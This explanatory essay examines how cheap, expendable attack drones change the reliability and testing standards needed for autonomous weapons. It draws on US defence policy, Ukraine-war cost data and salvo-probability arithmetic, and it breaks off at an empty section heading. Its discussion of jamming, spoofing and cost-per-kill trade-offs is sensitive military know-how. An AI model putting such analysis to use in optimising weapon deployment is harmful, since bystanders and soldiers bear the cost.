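# How Expendable Drones Change the Reliability Required of Autonomous Weapons

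## Autonomous weapons, expendable drones and how weapons are tested

An expendable drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies one mission and does not come back. Such drones have existed for decades, but the war in Ukraine turned them from a specialist weapon into an ordinary one. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides to drones. Both sides lose drones at a rate that no air force would accept for crewed aircraft. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ukraine was already losing up to 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and its forces still got useful results from the rest.

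An army that expects to lose most of its $1,000 drones has little reason to pay for a machine that almost never breaks. But software has begun to take over work that a pilot used to do, and the price of the airframe does not determine how reliable the software that steers a drone or picks its targets must be. A drone that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle costs its owner the same $1,000 as one that crashes in an empty field, but others bear most of the harm.

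### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

States have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon, and much of the debate uses the American one, from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023). In June 2026, the White House ordered the department to update this policy. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, even if it guides itself to them.

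The distinction therefore depends on who chooses the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that it does not depend on the weapon's technical sophistication. The primer also matches the categories to more familiar terms. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", and a fully autonomous one has the human "out of the loop". An operator-supervised weapon falls between the two, with a human "on the loop". It can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can call off the attack. The directive treats supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon.

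AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone, is a fairly clear example of a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator flies it and picks the target, but if the radio link drops, terminal guidance (software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target) can finish the attack. Similarly, operators of the quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 chose targets on their screens, and onboard software could keep the drones on course after the signal failed. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, instead searches for enemy radar transmitters itself and attacks those it finds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) observes that this arguably makes it an autonomous weapon. A weapon can therefore choose its own targets without advanced AI, at least when the targets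 broadcast their position.

Other cases are less clear because what a weapon can do may differ from what its users let it do. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. If so, the Altius is close to an autonomous weapon, but its users run it as a semi-autonomous one. STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2, says that a human operator performs the drone's strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against retreating forces with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, which STM disputes.

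How far anyone has gone in combat is also uncertain. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as an autonomous weapon, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. CSIS judges that no country has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that the V2U comes closest. (The same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so even within one analysis the term stretches.)

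The definition lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a group of targets instead of a single one, but it must be a particular group, such as a certain formation of tanks, not just a model of tank. This matters for cheap drones that armies launch in large numbers. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that a human selected the targets they hit.

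### Navigation and targeting

Software can take over two separate jobs from the pilot, navigation and targeting. Navigation means working out where the drone is and getting it to its destination. Targeting means detecting an object in the sensor data, deciding what it is (target recognition) and choosing it for attack. Terminal guidance falls between the two because it steers the drone, but only towards an object that a person or software has already chosen.

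The American categories depend only on targeting. A drone could fly several hundred kilometres without a radio link or satellite signal and still be a semi-autonomous weapon if a person had chosen its target. Much of the software used in Ukraine automates only part of a drone's mission. CSIS describes navigation aids and automatic target recognition as routine there, but as separate, narrow functions.

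The two jobs are separate, but a failure in one can cause a failure in the other. The Department of Defense directive classes certain homing munitions as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target only after launch. It does so because crews follow procedures intended to ensure that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are those the operator selected. This assumes the munition is in the right place. If it has strayed two kilometres, its seeker switches on over different ground, and the operator's choice no longer limits what it may hit.

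Electronic warfare is an important reason drones stray in Ukraine. Jamming means transmitting noise on a receiver's frequency so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. A jammer can cut the control and video link between drone and pilot, or drown out the faint signals of navigation satellites such as GPS. Spoofing means transmitting counterfeit satellite signals that make the receiver calculate a valid-looking but wrong position. A jammed satellite receiver typically stops giving a position, so the software can switch to another navigation method. With spoofing, the drone may fly to the wrong place with no sign of a fault, because the receiver keeps giving a position.

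Both techniques push armies towards autonomy. CSIS calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them crash or drift off course when they lose it. Jammers are much less useful against drones with software that can navigate by camera or keep tracking a target after the pilot loses the picture. CSET gave the same reason for autonomy in 2023 and added that it saves labour, because one operator can control several autonomous vehicles at once. A typical strike in Ukraine with one FPV drone (a small first-person-view aircraft that a pilot flies through its camera, usually with an explosive aboard) occupies three to six people by CSIS's count.

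Armies want the software because the pilot is cut off from the drone or in short supply, and neither reason requires it to be more accurate than a pilot. For a commander, the alternative to imperfect software is often a drone that achieves nothing, so a modest standard of performance looks reasonable.

### Expendable, attritable and durable systems

Military planners sort uncrewed aircraft by how readily they expect to lose them. Expendable systems fly only once. Attritable systems can return and fly again, but are cheap enough that their owners can accept losing some. Owners of durable systems plan to get them back every time. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024), a survey for the US Defense Department, gives the US Air Force's version of this scale, which calls durable systems "sophisticated".

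| | Number of uses | Cost | Tolerance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable | One | Very low | Loss is certain |
| Attritable | 1 to 100 | Low to medium | Varies |
| Durable ("sophisticated") | Many | High | Very low |

The term "attritable" became common through Replicator, a programme that Kathleen Hicks, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced in August 2023. Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers by fielding several thousand attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Soon after the announcement, CSET assumed a budget of $400 million to $800 million and estimated an average price of $8,000 to $400,000 per system.

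Replicator delivered systems more slowly than planned. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said that only hundreds were in the field by the summer of 2025. Officials also told the trade publication MeriTalk that deliveries were in the hundreds, with thousands more on contract. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced Replicator, and the Pentagon intends to bring its scattered drone efforts under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is to begin operating by October 2027, according to a memo reported in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

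At a Brookings Institution panel, the moderator explained "attritable", the term used by Hicks's department, as not having to worry too much about every system coming home (Brookings, 2025). CSET was more exact, and stressed that attritable does not mean expendable. Hicks had spoken of a working life of three to five years. An attritable drone must therefore carry enough fuel, and navigate well enough, to return to friendly forces. Its owner accepts the loss of some in combat and of an occasional one to "lower reliability". CSET adds in a footnote that random failures are acceptable, but systemic faults that cause repeated and significant losses are not, even in an attritable system.

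CSET was also stricter about lethal missions than about losing drones. If a pilot can do little to correct a drone in flight, the Pentagon must either develop and test substantial autonomy or prefer non-lethal missions, such as acting as decoys or electronic warfare.

Other writers have not distinguished "attritable" from "expendable". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, which reported the launch of Replicator, defined attritable as "expendable". The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2024) defined attritable systems as comparatively low-cost systems for which the department tolerates a greater risk of loss, a definition that would fit an expendable drone equally well.

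The labels "expendable" and "attritable" do not fit real aircraft neatly either. A one-way attack drone such as the Russian Shahed is expendable whatever it costs, because it destroys itself when it hits its target. So is an FPV drone with an explosive fixed to it. But a similar quadcopter that drops a grenade and flies home is attritable, so the label depends partly on the mission. The Switchblade 600 flies once and costs about $100,000, which makes it expendable on any of these definitions, but it was the first aircraft publicly known to be part of Replicator, a programme for attritable systems.

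The American MQ-9 Reaper is at the other end of the scale. It is a large armed drone that costs tens of millions of dollars and is built to fly for years. However, as CSET notes, the United States made no overt response when Russia brought one down in 2023, or when Iran shot down a still larger RQ-4 in 2019. The loss of even a very expensive aircraft is easier to accept when no pilot is aboard. The Reaper's smaller predecessor, the Predator, was the first aircraft to be called "attritable" in official US programme documents. A 1999 Pentagon test report used the term because each Predator cost less than $3.5 million. The term has since been extended to more expensive uncrewed "wingman" aircraft, which are meant to fly beside crewed fighters. US lawmakers set a ceiling of $10 million for an attritable one.

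Milonas and colleagues also count a small Skydio reconnaissance quadcopter, at about $39,800, as attritable, so the word covers aircraft whose prices differ by a factor of roughly 250. It does not correspond to any particular standard of performance either. To make an aircraft attritable, they write, designers have to lower its cost by changing its reliability, service life and maintenance, but as of 2024 the Defense Department had not defined a reduced reliability requirement for such aircraft. In July 2025 it reclassified its smaller drones as consumables, a category closer to ammunition than to aircraft. The department has said clearly that it will accept more losses, but it has been much less clear about how often, and in what ways, a drone may fail.

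### Reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will perform a required function for a stated time under stated conditions. In symbols,

R(t) = P(T > t | c),

where T is the time at which the system first fails, t is the length of the mission and c stands for the conditions. For a weapon that flies only once, testers can estimate this by the share of launches on which it does what it should.

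A reliability figure is incomplete without the conditions under which it was measured. Suppose that 90 out of 100 drones of one model reach their assigned area on a quiet test range, but only 40 out of 100 reach it under heavy jamming. Both estimates, 0.9 and 0.4, are sound, but a buyer who hears only the first knows little about how the drone will perform at the front. The Department of Defense directive defines a failure as any inability of a weapon to perform as intended, and its list of causes includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and human error as well as malfunctions and faulty code. Under this definition, a manufacturer cannot exclude losses to jamming from a drone's failures on the grounds that the enemy caused them.

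The choice of function matters at least as much, because a drone's reliability will differ between functions such as staying in the air for twenty minutes, arriving within fifty metres of the assigned point, and attacking nothing except tanks. An army may accept a crash on one flight in three without accepting that one attack in three may hit something other than a tank.

Software also fails differently from mechanical parts. Two motors from the same batch will usually wear out at different times, but an error in a program is present in every drone that runs the program, and the same circumstances can trigger it in all of them. Such an error is systemic in the sense of CSET's footnote, and a low price per drone does not make it acceptable.

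### The checks on a new weapon

A military normally puts a new weapon through several checks before it reaches the troops. In the United States, a drone with autonomous functions may face five. They appear below in their usual order, although in practice they overlap. For example, lawyers may begin their work while engineers are still changing the design.

Engineers begin with developmental testing to find out whether the weapon meets its specification and how it fails. They test components and software separately, often in simulation, and then fly the complete drone under controlled conditions that they can vary one at a time. For instance, they might switch off the satellite signal and measure how far the drone drifts. To test target recognition, they can show the software images that were not in its training data and count the mistakes.

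Operational testing checks whether the kind of troops who will use a weapon can carry out a real mission with it while an opponent tries to stop them. A drone that meets its specification can still do badly, perhaps because operators misread the display or because smoke hides the targets. The Department of Defense directive requires both developmental and operational testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans only for major acquisition programmes and others designated for that office's oversight, so a small purchase of cheap drones can go ahead without the director's review, although the drones must still be tested.

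Safety certification determines whether troops can store, carry, launch and recover the weapon without unacceptable risk of accidents to themselves or bystanders. American programmes follow Military Standard 882E, under which engineers list the hazards, rate each by severity and probability, reduce those they can, and ask an official with the necessary authority to accept the remaining risk. The standard has separate rules for software, which require more rigorous analysis and testing the more control a program has over something dangerous and the less chance a person has to step in.

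In the weapons review, military lawyers assess whether forces can use the weapon in accordance with international law, above all the law of war. They depend on the testers for their facts. For example, a lawyer cannot judge whether a drone can distinguish a tank from a tractor without evidence of how often it confuses them.

The last check, senior review, applies only to autonomous weapons. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They ask whether commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and whether the earlier checks were done well enough to support fielding the weapon. Two of the officials take part in both reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming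 attacks. An FPV drone with terminal guidance therefore needs no senior approval as long as a person chooses each target. If its makers add a mode in which the software chooses targets, the drone generally needs approval, even if operators seldom use that mode.

The directive requires further testing after approval when a software update changes how a weapon behaves, to make sure the update has not weakened its safety features. This is manageable for a missile that gets new software every few years, but a drone maker who revises the recognition software every month to keep up with enemy camouflage and decoys would have to repeat some of the testing every month.

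## Why a cheap weapon can be allowed to fail more often

If a $1,000 drone misses its target and harms nobody else, its owner has lost $1,000 and some time, and can send another. Castagnoli (2025), in a paper for the European army organisation Finabel, draws the usual conclusion that the drones in a swarm do not need to be highly reliable, because only a few have to reach the target. This reasoning applies only when the user alone bears the loss, and each extra launch is another chance to harm someone else.

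### The arithmetic of cheap launches

Let p be the probability that one launch hits the target, so that it misses with probability 1 − p. Suppose an army launches n drones and their failures are independent, meaning that one drone's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that they all miss is then (1 − p)^n, and the probability of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

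The average cost of a hit is simpler. If each launch costs c, then n launches cost nc and produce np hits on average, so the cost per expected hit is

nc / np = c/p.

Suppose a missile costs $100,000 and hits nine times in ten, while a drone costs $1,000 and hits three times in ten. The cost per expected hit is about $111,000 for the missile and $3,300 for the drone. A commander who wants to be fairly sure of hitting one target can launch seven drones together for $7,000. The chance that all seven miss is 0.7^7, or about 8 per cent, so the chance of at least one hit is about 92 per cent, slightly better than the missile's 90 per cent. If there is time to send the drones one by one and stop after the first hit, the average cost falls to about $3,300.

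The drone could be much less reliable than the missile and still compete with it. A hundred drones cost as much as one missile, and if each had only a 2.3 per cent chance of hitting the target, the chance that at least one would hit would match the missile's 90 per cent.

Real prices give similar results. Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that one American Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones, so the drones would achieve 13 times the effect even if nine in ten failed. For longer-range weapons, CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts the price of a Russian Shahed at $35,000 and its success rate at about 10 per cent, or $350,000 per target struck. Russia's most cost-effective missile in the same data, the Kh-22, got through about 95 per cent of the time but cost around $1 million per target. The data,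 which run to December 2024, do not separate Shaheds from cheaper drones and decoys, so Russia may have been getting even better value.

Drones that miss can also be useful. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, argue that Russia can accept a Shahed success rate of 10 or 20 per cent, especially as Ukraine has often shot the drones down with missiles that cost many times more. CSIS puts the cost of one type of interceptor at slightly over $1 million, nearly 30 times the price of the drone. But Ukraine also stops Shaheds with heavy machine guns and by spoofing their satellite navigation, which makes the exchange much less favourable to Russia.

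### When reliability is worth paying for

Reliability costs money, and at some price it stops being worth buying. Suppose engineers can raise the hit probability from p to p′, but this raises the full cost of a launch from C to C′. The cost per hit falls only if C′/p′ is less than C/p, or equivalently if

C′/C < p′/p.

Doubling p is worthwhile only if it less than doubles the full cost of a launch. If a $1,000 drone has no other launch costs, a better camera that raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 is worth buying at $600 but not at $1,500.

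By this rule, an improvement in reliability is worth most on an unreliable drone. Raising a drone's success rate from 10 to 20 per cent doubles its hits, which justifies almost doubling its cost. Raising the rate from 80 to 90 per cent justifies a cost increase of only 12.5 per cent. A commander who needs a 90 per cent chance of hitting a single target should pay somewhat more than the rule suggests. At p = 0.6, the commander needs three drones instead of seven, so each could cost up to $2,333 without making the salvo more expensive.

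The Pentagon is addressing the same trade-off by lowering prices. Its Drone Dominance programme buys small one-way attack drones in four rounds. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes a plan for the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders rose from 30,000 to 150,000. This 54 per cent price cut lowers the cost per hit only if the hit rate falls by less than 54 per cent.

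The programme's managers also want performance to improve. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told the US Senate that each round of trials would include more jamming of communications and navigation. They expected to buy over 200,000 drones for $1.1 billion. The plan two months earlier had been to buy about 340,000 for $1 billion, so they may now expect to pay more for each drone.

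### What the price of a drone leaves out

The full cost of a launch includes much more than the drone. Schuh (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of a Missile*, calls "cost-per-effect" a Pentagon buzzword and warns that it misleads when analysts count only the purchase price. Analysts can leave out costs that are the same for every weapon they are considering, such as communications satellites, but they need to include costs that recur with every launch, because an army with less reliable weapons has to launch more of them. Crews are an important recurring cost for FPV drones, since one strike can occupy several people. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* treats human attention as the limit on how much mass an army can use.

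If these recurring costs come to s per launch, then C = c + s. If s is $2,000, launching the $1,000 drone costs $3,000, so doubling its hit rate is worth up to another $3,000, or three times the price of the drone. An army with high launch costs should therefore buy better drones than it would if it considered only the purchase price.

Even so, recurring costs would have to be very high for the missile to be cheaper. In the earlier example, they would have to exceed $48,500 per launch for both weapons. Shortages of time and carrying capacity can matter more than money.

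Davis estimates that an operator flying one drone at a time could attack an approaching tank six times before the tank was close enough to fire back. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of a hit, six attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one, but if each has a 10 per cent chance, the figure is only 47 per cent. Having more drones in the trench would not help, because the operator has time for only six attempts. A failed attack also warns the crew, who may take cover or switch on a jammer, so later attempts may be less likely to succeed.

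Weight can remove the drone's advantage. By Davis's figures, an FPV drone weighs roughly a third as much as a Javelin missile. If the drone hits three times in ten and the missile nine times in ten, soldiers on foot must carry about the same weight per expected hit with either weapon.

The size of the warhead matters too. A Shahed carries about 110 pounds of explosive and a Kh-22 about 2,200, so on CSIS's figures Russia pays around $3,200 to deliver each pound to a target by drone and $450 by missile. The drone is the better buy against a transformer or a fuel tank, which 110 pounds can wreck, but not necessarily against a large reinforced building.

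Finally, the attacker must be able to tolerate a miss. Schuh discusses US Navy crews who fired missiles costing $2 million to $4 million at cheap Houthi drones in the Red Sea. The expense made sense because the missiles protected a $2.5 billion destroyer and the hundreds of sailors aboard. A ship's crew may have only seconds to correct a miss, while an attacker who misses a parked truck can try again the next day.

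### Faults that many drones share

The salvo formula assumes that drones fail independently, but often they don't. In a common-cause failure, one fault, such as jamming or a software error, defeats many drones at once. Let g be the probability that such a fault defeats the whole salvo, and let p now be each drone's chance of a hit when the fault is absent. The probability of at least one hit becomes

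(1 − g) × [1 − (1 − p)^n].

The part in square brackets can approach 1 as n grows but cannot exceed it, so the chance of success cannot exceed 1 − g, however many drones the army launches.

Suppose the enemy's jamming defeats every drone in one attack out of five, and in the other four each drone hits with probability 0.375. The average hit rate is still 0.3, as in the earlier example, but large salvos do much worse.

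| Drones launched | Chance of a hit if failures are independent | Chance of a hit with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 7 | 92% | 77% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% |

The cost per expected hit is $3,300 in both cases, because an average does not depend on whether drones fail one at a time or together. An army that tracked only that figure would not notice the difference. Trials on a single quiet day would not reveal it either, however many drones took part.

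Cheap drones are especially exposed to shared faults because manufacturers make them alike. If a hundred FPV drones receive commands on the same radio band, one powerful jammer can cut off all those within its range. Senator Mike Rounds warned at a hearing that an adversary would soon find a way to block a radio-controlled drone's communications (The Washington Times, 2026). A satellite link reaches further but makes the drones depend on the network's operator. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Russian developers began fitting drones with Starlink terminals at scale around the start of 2026. The operator could disable the link on all of these drones by blocking their terminals.

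Software that guides a drone without a radio link makes it less vulnerable to jamming. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that AI guidance has made Ukraine's newer medium-range strike drones much more resistant to jamming. National Security Journal presents free copying of code as an advantage of attritable drones, but the copies also contain the same errors. If a new camouflage pattern hides a vehicle from one drone's recognition software, it will probably hide it from the next hundred, so launching them all at once would only waste more drones.

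Buying different types of drone can reduce the risk that all the drones fail together. If each of two types has a one-in-five chance of failing as a group, and the causes are unrelated, both types fail in only one attack out of 25. But variety creates other problems. In *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions*, Borsari (2026) blames Ukraine's "zoo" of drone types and a shortage of standard munitions for problems with supply, reliability and safety.

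Drones can also help one another, so a formula that treats them as independent is too pessimistic. Davis draws on equations that the naval analyst Wayne Hughes developed for missile salvos, in which an attack succeeds when it exceeds what the defence can stop. If a site's guns and interceptors can stop eight drones at a time, no drones from a salvo of seven get through, but twelve from a salvo of twenty do. A larger salvo does not overwhelm a jammer, however, because the jammer affects every receiver in range.

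An army can make up for motors that fail at random by buying more drones, but extra drones won't make up for a software error they all share. A drone's low price is therefore a good reason to save money on its motors, but not on testing its software.

### The dispute over mass and quality

Military writers disagree about how much armed forces should rely on cheap drones. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, is a leading advocate of "precise mass", the use of accurate uncrewed weapons that are cheap enough to deploy in large numbers. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that precision was once so expensive that the United States had little competition, but that Iran, Ukraine and even the Houthis can now afford it. They want Washington to spend more on attritable systems, which are cheap enough to lose, alongside submarines and stealthy aircraft, which can survive because they are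 hard to find.

In *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argues that Russia has the most formidable counter-drone defences in the world, and that Ukraine's reliance on drones has let Russia concentrate on improving them. A hit rate of 0.3 this year may therefore fall to 0.15 next year, which would double the cost per hit.

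The hit rate also depends on an army's other weapons. Bronk points out that minefields slow the Russian forces in Ukraine, while artillery and missiles force them to disperse. If NATO bought drones instead of those weapons, the drones would be easier for Russia to counter, so NATO could not count on getting Ukraine's results.

Bronk's other arguments are weaker. One is that Ukraine was still losing ground in 2025 despite using millions of drones. But Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of soldiers and ammunition, as Bronk acknowledges, and it might have lost more ground without them. Bronk also praises guided bombs that cost $20,000 to $30,000 and can destroy anything from an armoured vehicle to a factory. They are excellent value once aircraft can reach the target, but their price excludes the aircraft and the campaign against enemy air defences needed to get there.

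Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024), in *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, defend expensive weapons on different grounds. They point to "virtual attrition", in which fear of attack makes an enemy fight less efficiently, for instance by hiding or pulling back. Cost-per-shot comparisons leave out this effect. After Ukraine used a limited number of advanced Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, for example, Russia moved part of its Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea.

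Cheap drones can impose severe costs even when they are vulnerable to air defences. *Precise mass in action* (Plichta, 2025) found this in Ukraine's one-way drone attacks on Russian military and industrial sites from June 2022 to January 2025. Plichta also wrote in Asia Times that attacks on Moscow had made Russia divert dozens of air defence systems to protect the capital.

Later events support Plichta, at least for large fixed targets. Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses* cites a Reuters report from spring 2026 that drone attacks had forced nearly all the major refineries in central Russia to stop or reduce production. A refinery is large, flammable and cannot move, so an attacker can keep trying. Troops facing an armoured assault have much less time. Bronk notes that many Ukrainian commanders still value anti-tank missiles and artillery for stopping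 such assaults, because these weapons respond faster and more reliably than FPV drones.

Bronk disagrees with Horowitz and Schwartz less than it first appears. He wants NATO to use cheap drones as decoys and jammers that exhaust Russian air defences and let better weapons through, and they recommend much the same combination. A decoy works if the enemy fires at it, so a poor hit rate hardly matters.

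The Pentagon still buys expensive uncrewed aircraft and ships (Klare, *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, 2025), but it is also investing heavily in quantity. In April 2026 it requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would receive $54.6 billion of this, up from $226 million a year earlier. The Pentagon is also looking for a cheaper replacement for the Reaper that could fly in large enough numbers to absorb losses and still overwhelm defences (Peck, *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper*, 2026).

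### A model of cheap and expensive attack drones

Borsari's May 2026 article in *Small Wars Journal* compares a €1,000 FPV drone with a €35,000 loitering munition when each is used against armoured vehicles. A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can circle over an area before diving on a target. In this comparison, an attack counts as a success only if it puts the vehicle out of action.

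The model multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack. The drone has to work and survive the enemy's countermeasures, the operator has to fly it accurately, and the warhead has to do enough damage. This helps to explain how a drone can fail most of the time even if no single stage is especially unreliable. If each of five stages succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 33 per cent of the time.

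Against an enemy without counter-drone defences, the FPV drone succeeds in 50 per cent of attacks and the loitering munition in about 80 per cent. Against a well-equipped enemy, the rates fall to 19 and 47 per cent. (One passage in the article gives different fractions for the second case, but its calculations use these.)

Borsari then simulated campaigns of 1,000 attacks, letting the success rate vary between campaigns. This resembles a milder version of the shared fault described above, because a lower success rate affects every drone in the campaign. Against the well-equipped enemy, FPV drones succeeded about 140 times in a poor campaign and 244 times in a good one. If each attack had an independent 19 per cent chance of success, the total would almost always fall between 150 and 230. The loitering munitions' results varied less, from about 430 to 507 successes, partly because Borsari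 assumed a less variable success rate for them.

Borsari estimated how many weapons a brigade would need to disable 450 vehicles in a bad campaign, assuming success rates of 14 per cent for the FPV drone and 44 per cent for the loitering munition. The brigade would need about 3,200 FPV drones, costing €3.2 million, or about 1,020 loitering munitions, costing €35.8 million. These prices exclude crews and logistics, which would have to cost more than about €15,000 per launch for the loitering munition to be the cheaper choice. The success rates are estimates from interviews, combat footage and other open sources, but the loitering munitions cost eleven times as much to buy, so they would still have the higher purchase cost even if the estimates contained fairly large errors.

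Borsari's case for the expensive weapon therefore rests mainly on supply and predictability. An army with secure supply roads can keep supplying its troops with thousands of FPV drones, as Ukraine does. A US Marine battalion on a remote Pacific island would have to ship and fly about three times as many weapons if it used FPV drones instead of loitering munitions, possibly under attack. The Marine Corps has chosen two loitering munitions, the Rogue-1 and the Bolt-M, that cost much more than ordinary FPV drones, but the Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* argues that the Corps needs precision weapons it can field on a larger scale.

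## Lost drones, missed targets and unintended harm

A failed launch raises the cost per hit by the same amount whether the drone crashes into a river or hits a school bus. The measure is adequate for comparing purchase costs, but it omits most of the damage an autonomous weapon can do when it goes wrong.

### The argument for a lower bar

The case for demanding less of cheap drones has four steps:

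1. The drone is cheap.
2. Losing one therefore costs little.
3. A high failure rate is therefore acceptable.
4. The army therefore needs less proof of reliability before it uses the drone.

Expendable drones are cheap, and losing one usually costs little, even counting the crew's time. But failure, in the broad sense used in the Pentagon's directive, also includes attacking the wrong vehicle. A drone's price doesn't measure what other people lose in such an attack, so it can't show that failures in general are minor.

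The same mistake affects the conclusion about how much proof is needed. An army that is content with three hits in ten does not need to know whether the true hit rate is nearer 25 or 35 per cent, so a modest number of trial launches is enough. But it will learn very little from those launches about an error that occurs once in several hundred flights, even if that error kills people.

The argument that expendable drones can be less reliable works if it is limited to the loss of the drones themselves. Because the drones are cheap, an army can accept frequent losses and needs less proof that they will survive. CSET made a similar argument when it accepted occasional losses due to lower reliability. It also wrote that developers of autonomous functions must address the risk of "inadvertent escalation", and using a cheap airframe does nothing to limit the harm escalation could cause.

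### Losses, misses and harm to others

A drone is lost when a failure makes it crash or prevents its return. An expendable drone that destroys itself on its target is not lost in this sense, because nothing has failed. A miss occurs when the weapon does not hit its intended target. Unintended harm occurs when the weapon strikes people or objects that the user did not mean to attack, including the user's own side. A single launch can involve all three.

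The nearest official term to unintended harm is "unintended engagement". The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines it as using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term includes collateral damage only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If fragments from an accurate strike on a tank wound a passer-by, and the commander had lawfully accepted that risk, the injury does not count as a weapon failure.

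The first version of the directive, issued in 2012, defined an unintended engagement as a use of force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version replaced that phrase with "against". Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the amended definition among the directive's problematic revisions.

The change could add some cases and remove others. If a drone dives at an ambulance but explodes harmlessly in a ditch, the old definition probably excluded the case, while the new one seems to include it. This helps testers, who can learn as much about target recognition from a near miss as from a hit. If a drone loses power and falls on a house, it causes damage, but it is less clear that anyone has used force "against" the house, so the new definition might exclude the case.

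The directive calls for developers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It gives no figure for "acceptable", but it links the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. On that principle, two weapons that could do the same harm need equally convincing evidence, even if one costs a hundred times as much as the other.

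Some cases are harder to classify.

A drone reaches a tank, but its warhead fails to explode and lies armed in the grass. The army has lost a drone and missed a target. If the warhead injures a farmer three weeks later, the same launch has also caused unintended harm, which testers will miss if they stop recording when the drone lands. Suppose 5 per cent of launches leave an armed dud and one dud in 50 eventually injures somebody. The duds then add 0.1 percentage points to the unintended-harm rate, the share of launches that end in unintended harm. Cluster munitions have caused the same problem on a much larger scale.

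If a drone's software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle and dives on it, the result is unintended harm, and also a missed target if a real armoured vehicle was nearby. A pilot who makes the same mistake on a blurred screen causes the same harm. An army comparing software with pilots should count both errors in the same way. Otherwise it will blame the weapon for the software's error and the individual for the pilot's, and the software will look worse than it is.

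When a drone turns back on its launch crew, the army that launched it bears the loss, as it does in a crash. But the crew members at risk are not the people in the office that saved money on the drone. Gladstone (2003), in *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited*, observed that soldiers can accept the risk of enemy fire but will not accept injury from their own malfunctioning weapons. Unintended harm therefore includes harm to friendly troops.

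**A miss that leaves defending troops exposed.** A drone misses an approaching tank, which reaches a trench and kills the soldiers in it. They died partly because the drone failed, but the enemy killed them, so this counts as a miss. Such a miss can do far more harm than the loss of a drone. The remedy is to hit more targets, whether with extra drones, better ones or an anti-tank missile. Making the drone more cautious about what it attacks would not have helped these soldiers, and could have made their position worse.

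When drones are cheap, an army can therefore accept losing them, and it can accept misses if it has time to try again, but the low price does not justify harm to a bystander or a friendly soldier.

Unintended harm can also hurt the user much more than losing the weapon would. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary that a single incident of friendly fire or civilian harm could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. That would give adversaries a reason to cause such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. If they did, a harm rate measured on a test range would understate the rate in combat, because nobody on the range was trying to make the drone hit the wrong target.

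### More launches mean more chances of harm

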